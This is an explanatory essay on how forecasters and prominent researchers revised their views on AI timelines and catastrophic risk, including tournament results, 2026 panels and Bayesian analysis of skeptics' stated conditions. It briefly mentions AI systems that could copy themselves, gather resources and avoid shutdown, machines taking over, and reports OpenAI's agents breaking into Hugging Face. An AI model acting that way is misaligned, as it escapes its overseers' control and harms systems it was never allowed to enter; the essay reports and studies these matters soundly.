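The experts had therefore given the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had (8.6 / 2.3). Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should have come to trust the experts more. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would produce a much larger number, but it would count the same evidence several times, because AI that improves faster than expected will probably beat expectations on every test.

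Being less wrong about mathematics does not by itself make the experts' 12% estimate for catastrophe trustworthy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions, and that both were too optimistic about climate technology. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and how much existential risk they expected. A forecaster can also be wrong about how soon a machine will solve Olympiad problems but right that people will be able to control it.

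### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, so its participants' answers can't show how they reacted to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's next project examined the same disagreement in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release. It brought together 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them isn't evidence of how divided opinion is in general.

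Skeptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in about 80 hours. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the discussions were not the reason they had moved. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues concluded in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that neither side had come much closer to the other. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

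Gates got a much bigger response from a single conversation, but the two results are compatible. Many of Gates's interviewees were probably hearing the arguments properly for the first time, while skeptics who had volunteered to spend two months on AI risk were more likely to know them already. Gates also counted even a slight lasting effect, whereas the institute asked for probabilities.

Some of the gap came from the project's definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse that left a tiny remnant of the world's population or economy. Readers pointed out that this excluded a future in which machines took over and kept many people alive. As a check, the institute had also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The concerned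 group's median was still 32 times the skeptics' on this question, compared with more than 160 times on existential catastrophe.

Both the skeptics and the concerned participants gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would match the best human experts at all intellectual tasks. Raising that chance to 100% would therefore multiply the skeptics' estimate of the risk by only 1.11 if nothing else changed. The groups differed more over what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

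The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century but were fairly worried about the long run. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, quite close to the concerned participants' 40%.

### What each side said would move it

The institute also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Each participant had to say how far an answer would move their estimate, which makes this the most direct study of what people say would change their minds.

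One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, because they said they would respond to a demonstration, though the theoretical arguments had not persuaded them. If there were no such finding, the concerned participants would become less worried, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

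Otherwise, the two sides mostly had different cruxes. The skeptics' strongest were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways, while the concerned participants cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI do what people intend. A breakthrough in that research might reassure a concerned participant without changing a skeptic's mind, because the skeptic had never expected the problem to be fatal.

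Even a top crux was expected to close only about 1 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the groups. Evidence that appears by 2030 could still matter a lot to the skeptics, because measuring in percentage points hides large changes in small probabilities. In an invented example, a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks METR has a 5% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, and would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%, if it did. A concerned participant puts the risk at 20%, thinks the finding has a 40% chance, and would go up to 26%.

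Each person's present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If METR finds nothing, the skeptic should therefore drop to about 0.05% and the concerned participant to 16%, narrowing the gap between them from 19.9 points to about 16. If METR does find the abilities, the skeptic's estimate becomes ten times as high and the gap grows to 25 points. An outsider who gives the finding a 22.5% chance, halfway between their views, would expect a gap of about 18 points.

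A skeptic can sincerely name a condition for changing her mind, see it met, and still be far less worried than people who are concerned about AI risk. If she put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, she would still call it very unlikely.

### The panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming it arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

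Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. AI Impacts' respondents were less cautious at the end of 2024, giving a 50% chance by 2042 of something that sounds harder. The panel answered more than a year later, after further rapid progress, so the difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded. Joining the results of different surveys into one trend could therefore be misleading.

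In its next round, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, a question described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. According to a report by the Greek news site Insider.gr on a Bloomberg article, the median expert gave 5% for 2100 and 0.3% for 2030, while the median superforecaster gave 2.4% and 0.1%.

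In 2022 the superforecasters had given a very similar event a 2.13% chance. Their 2026 figure was almost the same, even though AI had advanced far more than they expected. The experts' figure had fallen from 12% to 5%, most likely because the group of experts had changed, since the 2022 tournament had recruited partly from organisations that work on existential risk. The superforecasters were not all the same people in both years either. Still, by 2026 they expected general AI at least as soon as the experts did and thought it about half as dangerous, so a difference in expected timelines could no longer explain why the two groups disagreed about the danger.

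When the institute asked the panel to assume that AI would advance rapidly, participants' probabilities of catastrophe roughly doubled. For the median superforecaster, that would mean about 5%, still below the 10% to 20% that Hinton reportedly gave in 2026 for extinction alone, within only 30 years. The panel gave these answers in late spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

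## What moved them, and how far their own accounts can be trusted

Surveys and panels record how much people changed their views, but rarely why. Hofstadter, Hinton, Bengio and the three computer scientists whose views changed less all described what had impressed them.

| Person | Result named as the cause | Belief it overturned | Time from result to public change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
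| Hofstadter | ChatGPT and GPT-4, after a series that began with Deep Blue | Machines are centuries away from thinking fluidly | About 7 months from ChatGPT | Dates; he already feared being overtaken |
| Hinton | PaLM explaining a joke; copies of a network sharing what they learn | The brain is the better learner | About 13 months from PaLM | Dates, and how much he thought about extinction |
| Bengio | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | Deliberate reasoning needs ingredients the models lack | 4 months from ChatGPT, 2 weeks from GPT-4 | Dates and danger |
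| Aaronson | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 | Human-level AI is very remote, and nobody can usefully work on its safety yet | About 2 years from GPT-3 | Dates; his estimate of the danger stayed low |
| Grosse | Regular gains from scale | Progress is too slow for human-level AI to be worth discussing | No single result to count from | Dates, and how seriously he took the danger |
| Knuth | Claude's solution to his problem about cycles | A cooler opinion of generative AI, which he did not spell out | Weeks at most | Neither; only his opinion of what the models can do |

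Hinton's entry in the last column is debatable. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had always "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence and now thought there was a significant chance of it. Yet in 2015 he already doubted that people could control a smarter machine. Perhaps he believed this but gave it little thought, as Bengio did with Russell's argument. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he first refused, then said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%. The same rule would give extinction one chance in three if the alternatives were extinction, subjection and coexistence, so the 50% is hardly an estimate.

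### Fluent language without the missing ingredient

Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio had each thought that AI needed something existing programs lacked. Hofstadter thought it needed an architecture nearly as complicated as a brain, Hinton a new learning method, and Bengio extra machinery for deliberate reasoning. Then developers trained fairly ordinary networks on more text with more computing power, and the networks could talk about almost anything.

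When Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, he assumed, like most people in AI, that somebody would have to build the meanings of words into a machine before it could use words skilfully. Nobody ever gives language models anything like a dictionary. Wright suspects that even Hinton did not see then how far this approach could go.

When a new AI ability surprises a researcher, she usually learns only that one task was easier than she thought. If the ability also appears without something she considered necessary, she loses one of her reasons for expecting a long wait. Suppose she thinks human-level AI needs four discoveries that will take 20 years each, for a total of 80 years. She then learns from a chatbot that one of them was unnecessary, which leaves 60 years. She has also learned that she is not very good at judging what is necessary. If she now gives each of the other three only an even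 chance of being needed, her expected wait falls to 30 years.

Several of the cases don't fit this pattern well. EMI, which shook Hofstadter in 1995, was a small program that wrote music. A program that drew pictures impressed Aaronson, who had changed his mind about the pace of AI before ChatGPT existed. Hinton's comparison between brains and digital machines was an argument about hardware. Knuth is the clearest exception, because ChatGPT's prose impressed him in 2023 but only a piece of new mathematics made him say he would have to revise his opinions.

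LeCun and Mitchell saw the same fluent language and did not change their minds. LeCun thought AI lacked other abilities, and fluent conversation did not show that it had any of them. According to the description of Unsupervised Learning's podcast interview *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he still says that language models can't plan, predict the consequences of their actions or model the messy physical world, and he expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different approach. Hinton is closer to him on this than their quarrel suggests. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton said that a machine could in principle think without any senses, but that in practice it is much easier to build an intelligent system that has them.

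Language models' fluency mostly changed the minds of people whose theories had ruled it out. This is a better explanation than most of the anecdotes because it rests on earlier statements rather than anyone's memory of 2023. Hofstadter wrote about simple architectures in 2001, Hinton called for new methods in 2017, and Bengio had argued in his papers that ingredients were missing.

### The converts were listening to one another

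Hinton says a conversation with Grosse encouraged him to leave Google and speak out. Bengio says Hinton's Cambridge talk explained why human-level machines would soon become superhuman. Hofstadter told Kim that he had seen an interview with Hinton, whom he called probably the most central person in the development of these systems. He recalled Hinton saying that part of him regretted his life's work. But Hinton told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", so a listener's impression of how Hinton felt depended on which interview they heard.

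As far as the dates show, none of these contacts started the changes of mind. Hinton had already told Grosse what he feared when he got in touch. Bengio signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton spoke at Cambridge in May. Hofstadter mentioned the Hinton interview when Kim asked him about historical parallels, but did not say that it had persuaded him. The contacts probably did make each man more confident and more willing to speak. By 3 May, Bengio was telling the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, though he called Hinton a pessimist and himself more of an optimist (Associated Press, carried by Fortune, 2023).

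This affects how strongly three reversals count as evidence. Suppose three skeptics try a chatbot, and each has a 60% chance of changing his mind if human-level AI is near and a 20% chance if it is far off. If they judge separately, the chance that all three change their minds is 21.6% (0.6³) if AI is near and 0.8% (0.2³) if it is far off. Three reversals are then 27 times as probable if AI is near.

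If two of them simply follow the third, all three change their minds in 600 of the near worlds and 200 of the far ones, and the ratio drops to 3, the same as for one person. The real case must lie somewhere in between. For example, suppose a skeptic whose colleague has already changed his mind has an 80% chance of following in a near world and a 60% chance in a far one. The counts are then 384 and 72, and the ratio is about 5.

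Using the same chatbots may link the three more than their conversations do. Hofstadter and Bengio both tried ChatGPT and GPT-4 within months of their release, and Hinton used ChatGPT too. If fluent text makes a program look more capable than it is, it could have misled all three in the same way even if they had never spoken. The same is true of the thousands of researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey after ChatGPT's release, so their number adds less support to their new dates than it seems to.

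### Did the text fool them?

The converts may have read a mind into fluent text, as users of ELIZA did. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who is now president of the Signal Foundation, argues this forcefully. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that people seem to fall into a kind of trance when a system presents itself as an eager listener. She compared it to children telling ghost stories until everybody is terrified and finds it hard to disbelieve. Fear spreading this way would explain why several people became frightened at about the same time.

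This objection applies most strongly to Hinton, because he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that chatbots definitely understand, and repeated his argument that predicting the next word requires understanding. Marcus called this false in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He argued that a program with a big enough database could do a half-decent job of prediction by finding the most similar sentence and copying whatever came next. He wrote that he could do the same with enough Ancient Greek on file, without understanding Greek. He acknowledged that language models don't just look things up.

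Hinton and Marcus were partly arguing about different standards. Hinton said a system must be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately, while Marcus was describing a program that predicts it passably. A program can't predict well by copying alone, because if a writer has only ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences of 20 words. No database contains more than a tiny fraction of them, so a good predictor needs some way of handling new sentences. They disagree about whether that counts as "understanding", and the calculation doesn't settle it.

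The models' mistakes gave Marcus better evidence. Their output included the claim that two kilograms of feathers weigh less than one kilogram of bricks. They could also learn that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son and still fail to infer that she is his mother. He thought this failure was especially embarrassing for Hinton, who almost 40 years earlier had written a classic paper on networks that infer family relationships. Marcus also rejected Hinton's comparison between a chatbot's connections and a brain's, because the brain has more than a thousand types of neuron and the networks reproduce none of that variety.

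On the programme, Hinton offered a riddle as his evidence. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, because painting those would waste resources. Marcus complained that viewers saw this success and none of the failures that other researchers had documented. He was right that one riddle proves little, though later results, such as the solution to Knuth's problem, are much harder to explain as mimicry.

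Even if Marcus was right about everything in 2023, he would have shown only that Hinton's evidence was weak, and people can be sincerely persuaded by weak evidence. Marcus doesn't question Hinton's sincerity, and he saluted him for speaking out. He thinks Hinton is wrong about some of the science but right about the stakes, although Marcus worries more about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over.

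The theory that the text fooled them also fits the others less well. Bengio began by looking for ChatGPT's failures. Grosse told the New Statesman that the threat depends on powerful systems' ability to influence and control people, not on whether they are conscious.

### Freedom to speak

When Hinton left Google at 75, he told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely (Fortune, 2023), which could suggest that he had been worried for years and was finally able to say so. He gave Lazarus a longer and more ordinary list of reasons. He was finding it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He also wanted to praise Google, which would be more credible from outside the company. And he thought people who work for an organisation censor themselves, whatever it allows them to say.

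If Hinton had been censoring himself, his statements before 2023 would be a poor guide to what he thought. But self-censorship would most likely have hidden his worries about danger, and he voiced those to a magazine in 2015, while he worked for Google. He also told CBS News in March 2023, before the public learned in May that he was leaving, that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, Smithsonian Magazine reported. It is harder to see why self-censorship would have made him say 2070 if he expected something much earlier.

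Bengio and Hofstadter make the explanation even less likely. Bengio, as Fortune noted, never took a job with a big technology company, and Hofstadter was a university professor, so neither had to resign before he could speak. Both spoke in the same half-year as Hinton. Leaving Google probably explains why Hinton gave so many interviews in May, but it can't explain why all three had changed their minds by then or soon after.

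### Attention, and the harms that were already happening

Whittaker also questioned Hinton's motives. She told Fast Company that he was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" and enjoying his penitence after doing nothing for colleagues who had taken real risks. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and did not see Hinton at any of the rallies. She says Google forced her out in 2019, but the company says she chose to leave.

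A wish for attention is hard to disprove, but it should mainly affect what people say in public. Hinton first told Grosse of his fear in a private email. Hofstadter described his to 20 puzzled engineers in 2014, and Brooks initiated their phone call in 2023. Attention may still have affected how they later told their stories.

Money doesn't explain Hinton's change of mind any better. He is an investor in Cohere, the AI company run by Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer. Fortune reported that Gomez told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do and harmed practical policy work. If Hinton's investments had determined his opinions, we might expect him to agree with Gomez.

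The complaint about present harms is more substantial. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group, wrote a paper with colleagues in 2020 warning that large language models absorb and amplify the prejudices in their training text. She says Google fired her in the dispute that followed, while Google maintains that she resigned. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she says that Hinton was nowhere to be seen. Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of Google's ethics team (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), told the Associated Press that Hinton had spent a decade in a position of power at Google without speaking out, and that it was a privilege to skip over discrimination and hate speech and worry about something farther off.

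Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He said that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently. But he considered the possibility that much smarter machines might replace humanity a more serious threat.

His critics seem to be right about his silence, since he doesn't deny it. Lazarus reports that he loathed autonomous weapons and once left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, which makes it odder that he stayed away from the protests about drones. The charge does not fit Bengio, who had warned for years about biased data, job losses and automated weapons. In 2017 and 2018 he worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for developing AI responsibly.

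Whittaker suspects that superintelligent AI alarmed Hinton because it might displace powerful men like him, whereas discrimination didn't threaten him. That is harsher than Hinton's own remark about his children's lifetime, but both imply that he became alarmed when the danger came close to him. Either explanation could be true, and the danger could still be real. Gebru's paper shows that researchers had reasons to worry about increasingly large language models well before 2023, and those reasons did not depend on a machine reaching human level.

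### What an explanation given months later can establish

Journalists have published several versions of the story about the joke that alarmed Hinton. In Lazarus's account, Hinton names PaLM, as he did at Toronto. Fortune (2024), citing *Wired*, writes that he asked a chatbot to explain a joke he had made up. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, the program is ChatGPT, and he gives it brain teasers as well as jokes.

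All of these could have happened, but they imply different dates. Google published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022. If the joke that mattered was one Hinton typed in himself, he may have done it shortly before he emailed Grosse in February 2023, and the 13 months in the table would shrink to a few.

When someone says that a result changed his mind some months ago, his account is good evidence of what he now finds convincing but weaker evidence of what caused the change, because he would have to know what he would believe if he had never seen the result. Bengio saw ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the alarm of several colleagues within about six months, and he can't test which of them made the difference.

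Dated records can rule out some causes and confirm the order in which ideas came, but they too cannot show what caused a change of mind. In his essay, Bengio places his worry about misuse before his worry about losing control of AI. On 3 May 2023, before he wrote the essay, he told the Associated Press that his main concern was people using the models to spread disinformation, launch cyberattacks and destabilise democracies. That matches the order in the essay, so he probably did not rearrange it in hindsight.

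Hofstadter's change is harder to date, because his own memory is almost the only evidence of when it happened in the year between his *Economist* essay and his interview with Kim.

The most useful record would be Hinton's email to Grosse, because Hinton wrote it before the interviews began and to a colleague he had no need to impress. When Grosse described the email to the New Statesman about four months later, he did not mention a joke or a comparison with the brain, but he could easily have left them out of such a short summary.

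## Whether the conditions they had stated were sincere

Skeptics who explain why they changed their minds are relying on memory, but other people can look up what they said beforehand would change them. A stated condition is a result that a skeptic says, before it happens, would show that advanced AI is near or dangerous. The condition was sincere if meeting it would have made the skeptic think this more likely at the time.

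Readers can judge a skeptic's sincerity only indirectly, by checking whether the skeptic stated a specific condition before the result, whether a machine met it, and whether the skeptic then changed their view in the direction they had said they would.

In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner, a journalist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring how well experts forecast, mention a standard for being specific that they call "the clairvoyance test". A condition passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say whether it is met without asking what it means. "A program beats the world chess champion in a match" passes, but "AI shows real understanding" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as real.

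### What a pass should do to an estimate

Suppose a skeptic gives a 5% chance that human-level AI is near. She names a test and says a machine would pass it with probability 0.9 if human-level AI is near and 0.1 if it is not. Then a machine passes. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%.

She can still think human-level AI is probably far off, but she should consider it about six times as likely to be near as she did before.

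If she stays at 5%, she is now treating the test as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1, although she gave it a ratio of 9 before the result. She may never have meant what she said, or she may have learned that it was a bad test.

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why the second possibility is common. People are unsure how much intelligence each task takes, so the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people misjudged most. He thinks Deep Blue's victory mostly taught people that a program can play chess without techniques that work elsewhere.

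A passed test is weaker evidence when critics choose which test to talk about. Suppose skeptics have named ten tests, and machines have a 10% chance of passing each one even if human-level AI is far off. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If human-level AI is near, at least one pass is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, so someone who hears only that machines have passed one of the skeptics' tests should raise a 5% estimate that human-level AI is near to only about 7.5%.

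### When the skeptic blames the test

Our skeptic named only one test, so she can't use that excuse. She also can't go back to 5% by saying that the test was easy, because her figure of 0.1 should already have allowed for that. Suppose she chose that figure because she thought there was a 10% chance that the test was easy enough for a machine to pass while human-level AI was still far off. After a machine passes, she should think there is a 68% chance that the test was easy and human-level AI is far off, but she should still raise her estimate of the chance that it is near from 5% to 32%.

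To get back to 5% honestly, she needs more evidence, most obviously about how the machine passed. Suppose she finds that it used a narrow trick. She would expect this in 95% of cases if the test was easy and human-level AI is far off, but in only 10% if human-level AI is near. Her estimate then falls from 32% to just under 5%. If she had found a general method instead, it would have risen to about 90%.

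An honest skeptic should be able to say what about the method reassured her and agree that a different method would have alarmed her, rather than give an excuse that would fit any method. Yudkowsky met this standard in his reactions to two game-playing programs. He discounted Deep Blue because of how it worked, but AlphaGo seemed to him to use fairly general techniques, so he concluded that existing methods would probably go further than he had expected.

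A skeptic's earlier comments can also help distinguish the two. If a machine had failed the test, her estimate should have dropped from 5% to about 0.6%. Someone who spent years citing such failures as evidence that AI was far off can't decide after the first success that the test never meant anything, unless she also gives up the reassurance she took from the failures. It would also help if she named a better test before the next results came in.

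### How experts defend failed forecasts

Tetlock's research gives some idea of what to expect from real experts. For his 2005 book, he spent almost 20 years asking experts to estimate the chances of three possible outcomes of political and economic events. The economist Jason Collins writes in a summary, *Expert Political judgment*, that on average they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

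Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ones. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Under Bayes' rule, the skeptic in the example should raise her probability by 27 percentage points. If she updated like Tetlock's experts, she would end up at about 21% as a fox and 10% as a hedgehog. A small change is therefore normal for an expert and only weak evidence that she didn't mean what she said.

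Tetlock also went back to experts after their forecasts had come true or failed. He asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how well they had understood the basic forces at work. The experts who had been right gave themselves average ratings between 6.5 and 7.6, depending on the subject. Those who had been wrong gave themselves 6.3 to 7.1, so being wrong had barely lowered their confidence.

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he describes the defences they used:

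- The conditions for the forecast were never really met.
- Something unexpected broke the normal link between cause and effect.
- The predicted outcome almost happened.
- It hasn't happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is so hard to predict that one failure doesn't count against the theory.

In 1988, for example, some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later tended to point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Tetlock accepted that any of these defences could be correct in a particular case. But the experts who had been most confident used them most, and those who relied on them tended not to lower their confidence.

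Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often argued a near miss shouldn't count against them, but hardly anyone made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had nearly come true. That suggests also checking whether a skeptic would accept her own excuse from an opponent. Other experts said they had "made the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock changed the scoring to allow for such excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse.

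Both sides of the AI debate use similar defences. Mitchell objects that language models have not passed the Turing test, which amounts to saying that the condition was never met. Aaronson says he knows of no principle that would have predicted the progress, which is close to the last defence on the list. Bengio argues that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty, so if AI turns out to be harmless, he could say he had made the right mistake. Each of them may be right, but the defence alone is not enough reason to think so.

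### Hofstadter's specific conditions

Hofstadter is the easiest convert to test because he published his expectations about chess and music in 1979. He wrote that a machine would need general intelligence for chess and experience of life for music, but he didn't say that he would start worrying if a machine succeeded.

Hofstadter's chess condition was specific, and Deep Blue essentially met it in 1997. He then decided that chess had been a poor test, and Deep Blue's brute-force method was good evidence for this. He took years to ask what his mistake implied about his other judgements, but he had done so by 2014, which looks more like slow learning than evasion.

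Hofstadter's music condition was vaguer, because he hadn't said how close to Chopin a program had to come or who would judge. He could easily have dismissed EMI's music because the program recombined Chopin's own work, but he was shaken anyway.

Hofstadter's predicted dates for AI changed much less than his feelings about it. But in 1979 he had used music to make a point about the depth of the human spirit, not about dates, and the music-composing program EMI made him doubt that depth. That doubt is good evidence that he had stated his condition sincerely.

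He never set a comparable condition for language models. The nearest thing is his list of nonsense questions for GPT-3, but he hadn't promised to change his mind if a later model answered them sensibly. Still, he had taken some reassurance from failures like GPT-3's, and he gave up much of it within about a year as the models improved.

### Distance as a condition

Hinton and Bengio hadn't set specific tests for becoming worried. They had mostly said that human-level AI was a long way off, which implies that they would worry if they came to think it was close. Even perfect knowledge of AI progress wouldn't show whether that condition had been met, because it depends on each man's opinion of how close human-level AI is. But someone who is calm because he thinks it is far off should start to worry once he decides it is close, and both men did.

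If the skeptics who changed their minds had called dangerous AI distant only as an excuse, they could easily have adopted one of LeCun's other reasons to stay calm. Bengio also had a personal motive to do so, because he wanted to feel good about his work. He says that before 2023 the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel any threat. His attitude to the danger changed when AI systems became more capable.

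An implied condition like this is weak because the person who set it also decides when it has been met. Bengio's 2016 remark about answering questions on a paragraph was closer to a test, but he had not connected it with danger. His later alarm is therefore consistent with the remark, but it did not fulfill a promise.

Aaronson took the job at OpenAI before he had found the answerable technical question he had said he would need. Someone who sets a condition as an excuse not to do something doesn't usually start before the condition is met.

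### Mitchell and LeCun on the same questions

Mitchell came closest to stating a condition when she called in *Science* for tests with many unseen variations of each question. But she gave no pass mark, and she didn't say how much a pass would change her estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. Because she left both open, nobody can fairly accuse her of ignoring the condition. Readers can check her reasons for discounting exam scores without knowing her motives.

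LeCun's bet against autoregressive language models is much more specific and has a deadline. But it concerns which kind of system will succeed, so losing it would not commit him to thinking that AI is dangerous. When Rudyard Griffiths asked him what would make him concerned, he explained why he was right instead of naming a result. Collins reports a similar pattern from Tetlock's research, in which experts tended to estimate the odds of an event as though their own view were correct and rarely asked how likely it would be if they were wrong. A skeptic needs both probabilities to work out how much a result should change her mind.

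So the test gives no verdict on either of them, since neither had said beforehand that a fluent chatbot would change their mind.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, named warning signs that he called "canaries", after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that this works only if the signs appear long before human-level AI. If safety research takes ten years and the signs appear three years ahead, the research would finish seven years late even if Etzioni acted exactly as he had promised.

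### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued more broadly that no warning sign short of human-level AI itself would convince everyone that it was close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay in which he made this argument.

He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. At that rate, someone should respond in 98% of groups of three (1 − 0.25³). In fact, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students seated with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while watching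 how the others react.

Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when an alarm sounds because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of evidence, like the smoke, but no shared signal, like the alarm. Someone could always dispute a new result by saying that the task had turned out to be easy.

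Yudkowsky also doubted that skeptics had thought much about what would change their minds. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, he asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One said a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The best score then was 50% to 60%, and a few months later a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky thought that anyone able to rule out advances for decades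 should have found it easy to name something that wouldn't be done within two years.

He considered an estimate of "50 years" weak evidence, because people give it both when a technology is 50 years off and when it is nearly finished. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. A reader's comment shows how such an estimate could still be honest. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls however many you have already made, even if the next roll will be a 1. Researchers waiting for an unpredictable discovery could likewise give the same estimate every year, unless new results suggested that the odds of success were improving.

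Yudkowsky inferred from skeptics' articles that they would believe human-level AI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine impressed them as smart in conversation. He thought these signs would come too late, and that a machine able to meet the last criterion would already be human-level AI.

### How far the reversals of 2023 count against him

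Yudkowsky was wrong about the last criterion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed Hofstadter and Bengio in conversation, but neither man thought these systems were already human-level AI. Bengio also came close to meeting the criterion about tools, since he shortened his timeline partly because he thought his own research might supply what was missing. At least one prominent skeptic therefore responded to the kind of evidence Yudkowsky had found in skeptics' articles before human-level AI existed.

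The reversals also count against what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. He argued that people who ignore a danger 30 years away are unlikely to start behaving sensibly when a sign suggests that it is five years away, because whatever made them ignore it will still be there. Bengio read Russell's book in 2019 and went on much as before, but he signed the pause letter within four months of ChatGPT's release and then changed his research. His change is the kind Yudkowsky considered unlikely, though one man doesn't refute him, since he was talking mainly about institutions and general tendencies.

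The events of 2023 support Yudkowsky's main point. He wrote that some people who considered themselves sober and skeptical might one day be unnerved enough to say that human-level AI was perhaps only 15 years away, while others still protested that nobody knew how to build it. Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years includes that figure, and LeCun was soon arguing with Bengio on stage in Toronto. But Yudkowsky called his scenario implausibly specific, so he deserves credit mainly for predicting that the disagreement would continue.

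Later results didn't end the dispute over whether the conditions were sincere. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would work as an alarm if people agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, but there was no such agreement. The same source notes that chess, Go and the Turing test had all been proposed as signs, and that most people didn't conclude human-level AI was imminent when machines passed them.

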